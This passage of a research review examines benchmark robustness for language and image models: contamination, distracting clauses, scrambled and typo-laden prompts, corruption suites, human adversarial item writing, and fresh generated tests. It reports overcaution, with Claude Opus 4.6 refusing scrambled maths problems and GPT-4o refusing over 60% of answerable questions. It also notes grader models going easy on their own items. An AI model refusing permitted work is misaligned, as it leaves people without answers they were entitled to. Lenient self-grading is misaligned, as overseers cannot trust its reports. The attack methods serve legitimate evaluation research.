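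The same procedure had little effect on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems. All three models solved at least 96.6% of the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have improved on MAWPS, from at most 92.2% of the source problems to 96.6% of the altered ones. These collections have also been public for years, so contamination could have inflated their scores. The results are still compatible with contamination on GSM8K, because having memorized an answer helps little when a model can easily work it out.

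A model can also know the subject of a question without having seen the question itself. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this familiarity in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, in ten different ways per article, following rules that kept the text coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. They also searched the web to check that the invented names did not already exist, which is unusually good evidence that the altered texts were new to the models.

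All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the invented texts when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points overall (give or take about 3), 4.8 on arithmetic questions and 11.3 on questions that needed other kinds of inference. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions.

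Tighidet and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers were rarely the true facts about the original subject, such as the Apollo programme, which suggests that the models were not ignoring the text and recalling stored facts. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7.0 points on questions that only required finding an answer in the text, so the loss was not specific to reasoning. Unfamiliar names and facts may make a text harder for the model to use in general. This explanation fits distribution shift better than contamination, though the models' familiarity with the original names and facts still comes from the training data.

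### One irrelevant clause

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be due to chance. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

o1-preview still solved 94.0% of the problems after two relevant clauses were added, but only 77.4% after one irrelevant clause was added, so the added length or complexity cannot explain the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem before asking the question. This hardly helped Phi-3 and similar models, although it helped some weaker ones considerably.

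"GSM-Symbolic" interprets the failures as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. But some of the problems are less clear-cut than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the shopper plans to donate some of each. A careful person might assume that the donation was supposed to count, since people seldom mention a condition for no reason. On such problems, part of the drop in accuracy may come from a debatable answer key.

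Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated the effect of the clause's meaning from the effects of its length and its numbers. The original GSM-NoOp was never released, so they made their own version. They used a language model to generate three clauses for each template and chose one that was a plausible distraction but did not affect the answer. They also wrote two kinds of harmless filler of matching length. One repeated the misleading clause's numbers in a neutral description, and the other contained no digits. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning.

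| Addition to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without digits | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Filler with the same numbers | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Misleading clause | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| A clause that requires one more step | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

Extra length alone had almost no effect. For Llama, numbers added about 4 points to the drop, and the misleading meaning added about 12 more. The misleading meaning accounts for 70% to 87% of the total drop in the three models. Contamination cannot explain why the misleading clause had a different effect from the filler, because both versions of each problem were equally new.

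The size of the drop depends heavily on who writes the irrelevant clauses and how the test is run. Gemma 2 9B lost 57 points on the clauses that Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote and 30 on those that Qu and Gomes wrote. The two studies also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

Qu and Gomes then tested where in Llama 3.3 70B's 80 successive layers the misleading clause causes the error. Using problems that the model solved with the filler but failed with the misleading clause, they ran the misleading version and, at one layer, replaced the model's internal representation of the question with the one from the filler version. Up to layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the final answer. By layer 36, it had almost none, so the wrong solution was already set. In ordinary problems, the model selects the operations within the same range of layers, before it fills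 in the numbers. The misleading clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong operations, as when it subtracts the small kiwis.

To test this, the researchers identified 297 attention heads in those layers. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching them all off cut accuracy to 2% on problems the model normally solved, while switching off the same number of random heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that counteracted the distraction corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads. Doubling the output of the heads that reinforced the distraction also corrected 33%, so the two groups' effects are not simply opposite.

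The finding weakens the claim that language models merely match patterns, since the same model follows an orderly procedure on problems without the clause. It does not explain why the weakness remains after training, but one possible reason is that school problems seldom contain a number that the solution does not need. Using every number would then work on the training data but fail when a problem includes an irrelevant one, just as identifying waterbirds by the water in the background fails for a duck in a field. The effect of filler containing numbers supports this explanation, but a proper test would train models on problems with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

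### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on problems from the AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. They changed the text in 13 ways but left the mathematics the same. Some changes insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replace words with their opposites and supply a key. Others reverse the word order, interleave the words or letters of two problems, or write the text in a grid that must be read alternately up and down. The prompt explains how to undo every change except the double negatives.

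Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did much worse: Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%, and some fell to zero on certain changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. The refusals matter in practice because someone with a scrambled problem still gets no answer, but they are weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

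The large drops in the open-weight models' scores are also hard to interpret, because a model could fail by decoding the altered text wrongly, running out of space, or being unable to solve the problem. Decoding is an additional task for a language model, although Golikov and colleagues argue that the changes leave the difficulty the same because a person with pen and paper can easily undo them. A model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and alternating the letters of two problems breaks up the usual tokens. Each answer also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong.

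Accuracy can depend heavily on how the text must be decoded. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Only the direction of the text differed. Text that runs down columns is rare, so the lower score looks like an effect of distribution shift in the form of the text.

Golikov and colleagues also ran a test that required no decoding, in which models solved several ordinary problems in one response and were scored only on the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, even with a limit of 128,000 tokens. While working on the last problem, the models the researchers examined still directed between 10% and 16.5% of their attention to the earlier ones. The researchers believe this distracts the models, but they did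 not test whether removing the attention restored accuracy. Whether or not this attention is the cause, a model can do worse on an unaltered problem because of what comes before it, and a benchmark that presents one problem at a time would miss this.

GPT-5.4's small loss shows that rewording doesn't always cause a large drop in a language model's score. It doesn't show that the model would ignore the small kiwis, because Golikov and colleagues announced most of their changes and explained how to reverse them, whereas a misleading clause comes without a warning. Qu and Gomes tested only open-weight models from 2024, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.4 has the same weakness.

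### Typing errors and stray quotation marks

Scrambled text is unusual, but typing errors and odd formatting are common. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied such changes to widely used benchmarks, including six multiple-choice tests. An automated judge found that 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the information needed to answer them, and human annotators checked some of the riskier changes. For each model and test, the researchers took the change of each type that lowered the score most. The table gives these drops in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

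| Model | Errors within or between words | Spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Errors in the words hurt large and small models by similar amounts. Padding around the prompt hurt mainly the open-weight models, especially Llama 3.1 8B. Such padding doesn't make a question harder to understand, so a drop of 21.6 points is unlikely to reflect missing knowledge. The models had to reply with an option's letter, and the padding may have changed the format of some replies as well as their content. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, but a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have turned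 the questions into the standard prose that other models handle best.

Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to word-level errors. Its average accuracy loss across three kinds of error fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours counts as an altered ranking, but some changes reordered the models more than that. When the prompt contained no solved examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks produced a ranking that had a correlation of only about 0.65 with the old one. A single skill level per model could explain the stable ranking of image classifiers on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but not these results, because padding lowers some language models' scores far more than others'.

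### How much of the variation comes from wording

Averages can hide changes in individual answers, since a new wording may turn some right answers into wrong ones and an equal number of wrong answers into right ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore measured how often the answer to the same question changes. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings for which a model answers question i correctly. Each single answer scores 1 or 0, and the total variance of these scores splits into two parts:

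variance of the scores = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance of pᵢ is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another, and it is zero when the wording never matters. Romanou and colleagues call this average's share of the total the model's brittleness. Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

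Rewording can account for half of the variance in a model's results without halving its accuracy, because a very accurate model has little variance and a few changed answers can make up a large share of it. The figure of one half is an upper limit because the researchers ran each version only once, and a model that picks its words partly at random may change its answer even when the question stays the same.

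A model can have a brittleness of one half without its accuracy dropping on an altered benchmark. Suppose that it answers 64% of questions correctly in every wording and 4% incorrectly in every wording. For each of the other 32%, half of the wordings produce the right answer. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the part due to wording is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, so the model's brittleness is one half. Its accuracy is 80% on average and could be 80% under every fixed rule for rewording, but someone who could choose the worst wording for each question would reduce it to 64%.

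### Fixed changes and searches

The example shows why a score on an altered benchmark does not measure adversarial robustness. Barker and colleagues call their altered problems "attacks", but they kept every valid problem, whether or not a model failed on it. Golikov and colleagues also made the same 13 changes for every model. The misleading clauses come closer to an attack because people chose them as likely distractions, but without first testing them on a particular model.

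Romanou and colleagues came slightly closer to an adversarial search by selecting the most harmful of several changes after seeing the results. Three kinds of word-level error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 2.8 points. Choosing the worst kind for each test raised the loss to 6.5 points. Some of that increase is probably noise, since the worst of several imprecise measurements tends to look worse than it is. They also applied pairs of changes to Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The worst pair lowered its score by up to about 45 points, far more than any single change did. They still chose changes for a whole test at a time, whereas an attacker would choose separately for every question.

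None of these studies ran such a search alongside its fixed changes, so the gap between the two remains unmeasured for these models. Yang and colleagues' correlations are based on too few results to estimate it. A direct test would let an attacker try several valid wordings of each question and keep the first one the model answers incorrectly. In the invented case, if wordings succeed or fail independently, five tries per question would lower the accuracy from 80% to 65%. The test would also need a comparison in which the attacker asks the original question five times. If that caused as many failures, the model's answers would be unstable regardless of wording.

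## Which changes to a benchmark expose which failure

Even if a single flaw caused both failures, testers would still have two things to measure. Suppose a classifier relies on the faint sensor pattern of one photographer's camera. Testers could count how often the missing pattern leads to a wrong answer on photographs from other cameras, and they could use an attack to look for the smallest change to the pattern that reverses an answer. Two classifiers could lose the same accuracy on new cameras even though one withstands changes four times as large as the other.

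A noise test could replace an adversarial test, or the reverse, only if a formula reliably converted one result into the other. Ford and colleagues have such a formula for flat decision boundaries, but it fails for the MNIST network that resisted small perturbations and did badly on noise. If the two failures share a cause, one remedy might fix both, but developers would still need both tests.

What a test exposes depends largely on whether its makers chose the items by looking at a model's errors and, if so, which model's.

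### Corruption suites

Corruption suites are built without looking at any model's errors. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions because the suite is meant to measure how models handle changes they have not seen.

Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so the score compares each model with AlexNet. For corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s,

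corruption error = Σ E(model, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which was 76.7% for ResNet-50.

A second version of corruption error, the relative version, subtracts each network's error on clean photographs before dividing. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, which looks like clear progress. Its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5 = 99%, because the corruption adds almost as much error to ResNet-50 as to AlexNet.

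These scores measure average performance under one kind of distribution shift and give little information about how a network would perform against an adversary. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by gradually tilting or brightening a photograph, and counted how often a network's answer changed. A defence called adversarial logit pairing made the answers considerably steadier, although attackers had already found ways around it.

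A corruption suite can also stop testing for distribution shift when training data changes, even if its own images stay the same. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that noise and blur were new to networks trained only on ImageNet, but are common in the huge image collections used to train later models. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model has seen similar corruptions in training.

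A newer test set than ImageNet-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, web images were about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new set. Among 58 image models, scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new set still varied widely.

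Low scores on these images do not prove that novelty caused the errors, because the distortions also remove information. The researchers set the highest intensities so that either people or one standard network would do no better than guessing. To avoid mistaking unreadable images for weaknesses in the models, they also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best of these people.

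### Photographs that fooled one network

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used model errors to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded photographs from websites and discarded any that a pair of ResNet-50 networks got right or nearly right. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, then picked clear pictures by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the hand selection left 80.

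Only about one dragonfly photograph in a thousand was included in ImageNet-A, so a 2% score doesn't mean that a model recognises 2% of dragonflies. The score can show that certain errors exist and that other models share them, but not how often those errors occur in use. The photographs are still easy for people, whose accuracy the researchers estimate at about 90%.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A for networks from 2020 or earlier.

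| Network and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on images with pasted-in pieces of other images | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as much labelled data | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

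ImageNet-A is good at exposing spurious features. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. ImageNet-A is poor at measuring resistance to small perturbations, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title. Adversarial training, which makes networks much harder to attack, slightly lowered the ImageNet-A score. The scores with and without it were both so close to zero that the difference means little, but there was certainly no large gain like the one an attack would have shown.

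### Questions written to fool a model

People can also write new items while a model responds. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this for language inference. Each round went as follows:

1. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer composed a sentence that deserved this label and tried to make the model choose another. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label.
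3. The writer stopped after a success or after a set number of attempts, which was five in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. Other people checked the successful sentences and discarded those whose label was disputable.
5. The researchers set aside some verified errors as a test set, trained a stronger model on the rest of the data, and began the next round against it.

The writers were adversaries, but they had no perturbation budget to stay within and could write any sentence that fit the label. Their successes therefore show that the model makes errors an ordinary person can find, but don't measure how far a given sentence is from the nearest error. Many of these successes would also count as distribution shift, since the passages were much longer than the image captions in SNLI, part of the model's training data.

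*Dynabench* (2021) turned the method into a public platform where people could attack current models on several tasks, with each round starting from the best model available. It is unclear how long such rounds keep producing better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after three rounds. Another design guarantees further progress but is much more complex to run.

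### What freezing does to an adversarial set

Once researchers publish the items that fooled one model, the set becomes a static benchmark for an unusual distribution. Every later model gets a score averaged over the same items, whatever its own weaknesses are.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Nie and colleagues' models on the three test sets and shows how much the choice of target matters. Guessing would give 33%.

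| Model and training data | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against a stronger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, existing datasets (target of round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, the same datasets | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, plus more data and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
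| RoBERTa, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data and was only 1.3 points more accurate on SNLI, scored 47.6%. That gap doesn't measure how much more robust RoBERTa was, because nobody had searched for RoBERTa's errors in that round.

The ranking reversed on round 2. The RoBERTa model that the writers had attacked scored 19.3%, nearly 10 points below BERT, although it was more accurate than BERT on both ordinary test sets.

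The frozen sets are still useful because some errors are common to many models. Networks that played no part in selecting ImageNet-A's photographs also misclassified them. But a later model's high score on a frozen set shows only that it avoids its predecessors' errors, so people have to attack the later model itself to find its own.

### Items generated afresh from rules

Freezing a benchmark also exposes it to contamination, and one response is to generate new items for every evaluation. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that answer questions from supplied documents. These models should decline to answer when the documents are defective, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.

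They wrote 176 rules for adding defects to questions or documents. The rules cover six types of defect, including ambiguity, contradiction and missing information, at three levels of intensity. At the lowest level, the model being tested should notice that it can still answer. Four language models applied the rules and then checked all the results, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. They checked each other's items because models tended to be lenient with their own work. In one of the two test sets, they approved 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of the others'.

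The researchers started from questions that leading models had answered correctly, so the added defects probably caused most of the failures. Claude 4 Sonnet correctly identified the reason to refuse in 73.0% of single-document cases but only 36.1% of multi-document cases. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which a test containing only defective documents would not have shown.

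Muhamed and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for fresh items. Let Δ be the largest gap, over a series of evaluations, between the quantity a static test measured at the start and the quantity it ought to measure now. Let ε be the error that testers are willing to accept. If Δ is larger than ε, the probability that a static test with n items is wrong by more than ε at some point is at least

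1 − 2exp(−2n(Δ − ε)²).

Suppose that a benchmark's expected score differs from the true accuracy by 10 percentage points and that the acceptable error is 5. The probability that the measured score is off by more than 5 points is at least 98.7% with 1,000 items and practically 100% with 10,000. Adding items makes this more likely because it reduces the random error but leaves the gap. Fresh items remove the gap. With about 1,200 independent fresh items in each of ten evaluations, all ten scores would be within 5 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence.

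The researchers call Δ "contamination drift", but their proof keeps the model fixed and lets the distribution of relevant items change, so it describes distribution shift better than memorisation. The effect of memorisation is simpler to calculate. If a model can solve 70% of new items and has memorised a third of the test, it scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 70% = 80%. It would also score 80% on a test ten times as large if a third of that test had leaked.

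The guarantee for fresh items holds only if the items are independent. The single-document set has 1,600 items, but they come from only 100 original questions, so they carry less information than 1,600 unrelated ones. Developers could also train a model on items made with the same 176 rules. The exact test items would still be new to the model, but it would have trained on every type of defect in them, so the test would no longer measure performance under distribution shift. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this risk and that artificial defects may be tidier than those in real documents. Since the rules do not depend on the errors of the model under test, even an unlimited supply of items would not measure its performance against an adversary.

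### Measures that look beneath the average

Testers can also learn more from the items they already have. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY, which describes how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They sort the items into k groups on which the model's predictions are similar. Let wᵢ be the share of items in group i, aᵢ the accuracy on that group, and μ the overall accuracy. Each group receives a weight

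pᵢ proportional to wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Then

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k.

The result is 1 when all groups have equal weight and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. b sets how far a group's accuracy can be from the average before the group loses most of its weight. b is about 1.48 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02.

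In this made-up example, a benchmark has four groups of equal size and every model averages 70%.

| Accuracy on the four groups | HARMONY | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 1.00 | 70% |
| 72%, 71%, 69%, 68% | 0.97 | 68% |
| 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% | 0.97 | 50% |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 0.79 | 40% |

HARMONY detects the weak group in the last row, but because b grows with the spread of the accuracies, it gives the second and third rows the same value. If a distribution shift changes only the proportions of the groups, the second model's accuracy must stay between 68% and 72%, but the third's could fall to 50%. The lowest group's accuracy is therefore a better guide to the harm such a shift could do. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to group scores and say that it doesn't measure robustness to outside shifts or freedom from contamination.

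One study covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. Removing overly similar items left accuracy about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed it significantly on PubMedQA, which is about medical research. The average score on PubMedQA is therefore more sensitive than the average on BoolQ to the mix of questions its makers happened to include.

Other researchers want to judge individual answers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new names, typing errors or an irrelevant sentence. They must predict whether the model would still solve the problem after the change, and may use the model's internal activity to do so. The organisers determine the right prediction by running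 the model on many changed versions of the problem. Final results are due in December 2026.

In a trial with one model, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted whether an answer was fragile with 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), and one based on the model's confidence reached 69% (±10). Guessing would give 50%. Better methods could let developers check an answer's reliability without running the model on many altered problems. However, the organisers count an answer as fragile only when the model fails on most of the altered versions, so an answer would pass even if the model failed on 40% of them, although an adversary needs only one failure.

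Štefánik and colleagues also list steep drops on single problems, such as GPT-5.2 falling from 100% to 60% after a rewording and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% after typing errors. These are selected examples rather than averages. All the listed percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per version. With so few runs, a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be due to chance.

### Attacks on the model under test

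A live attack searches for errors in the model being tested, so the changed inputs are not fixed in advance. Let R be the share of test items on which no permitted change causes an error, and let R_k be the share that the model still gets right after k attempts on each item. The attacker may overlook errors, so R_k is only an upper bound on R. That bound can be useless, as it was for the ImageNet defence that Uesato and colleagues broke with a stronger search. A lower bound requires proof that no permitted change causes an error.

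R_k can only fall or stay the same as k grows, so the score means little unless it is reported with the effort spent looking for errors. Nie and colleagues found that verified errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, while the average time per verified error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. *Dynabench* reports that writers in the "Beat the AI" project also needed more time as the models improved.

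The result should include the number of attempts, because more attempts can make a model look less robust. If each attempt succeeds independently at these rates, five attempts per passage would fool the first model on roughly 64% of passages and the second on 34%, while ten would fool the second on 57%. Someone who compared 64% with 57% without knowing that the second model faced twice as many attempts would miss most of the improvement.

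A useful report would state which changes the attacker could make, how many attempts or how much computation the attack used, and what the attacker could see. For human attackers, skill and pay matter too. Nie and colleagues raised the pay of the people writing the attacks as the rounds became harder, and they caution that error rates are comparable only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult.

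Even a very thorough attack on ordinary test photographs leaves natural shift unmeasured.

### The case for keeping static tests

Static tests make small differences between models easier to detect. Suppose model A gets 80% of items right and model B gets 82%. If each answers its own random set of 1,000 items, the difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the 2-point lead could be chance. If both answer the same 1,000 items, and B alone is right on 4% of them and A alone on 2%, the margin is about 1.5 points and the lead is probably real. A generated test has the same advantage if every model receives the same fresh items, but loses it when testers compare this year's model with last year's.

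Reusing fixed items also saves labour. At the average of 283 seconds per verified error in Nie and colleagues' project, writing 1,000 new items would take about 79 hours, not counting the time spent checking them, and the work would start again for the next model. Graduate students spent several months selecting the photographs for ImageNet-A and its companion set, but running a new model on either set takes no further human labour.

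Static tests can also rank models well when their absolute scores are misleading, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed. But rankings are not always stable, since stray quotation marks and line breaks were enough to change the ranking of language models.

Benchmarks that change over time still need fixed versions. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) surveys tests for robots and other AI systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings. It describes a system that would find a model's failures and turn them into new test scenarios. It recommends numbered releases, held-out items for validation, human approval of new cases, and records of which model and scoring program produced each result. Without those records, readers couldn't tell whether a lower score on a new release came from a worse model, harder scenarios or a different scoring program.
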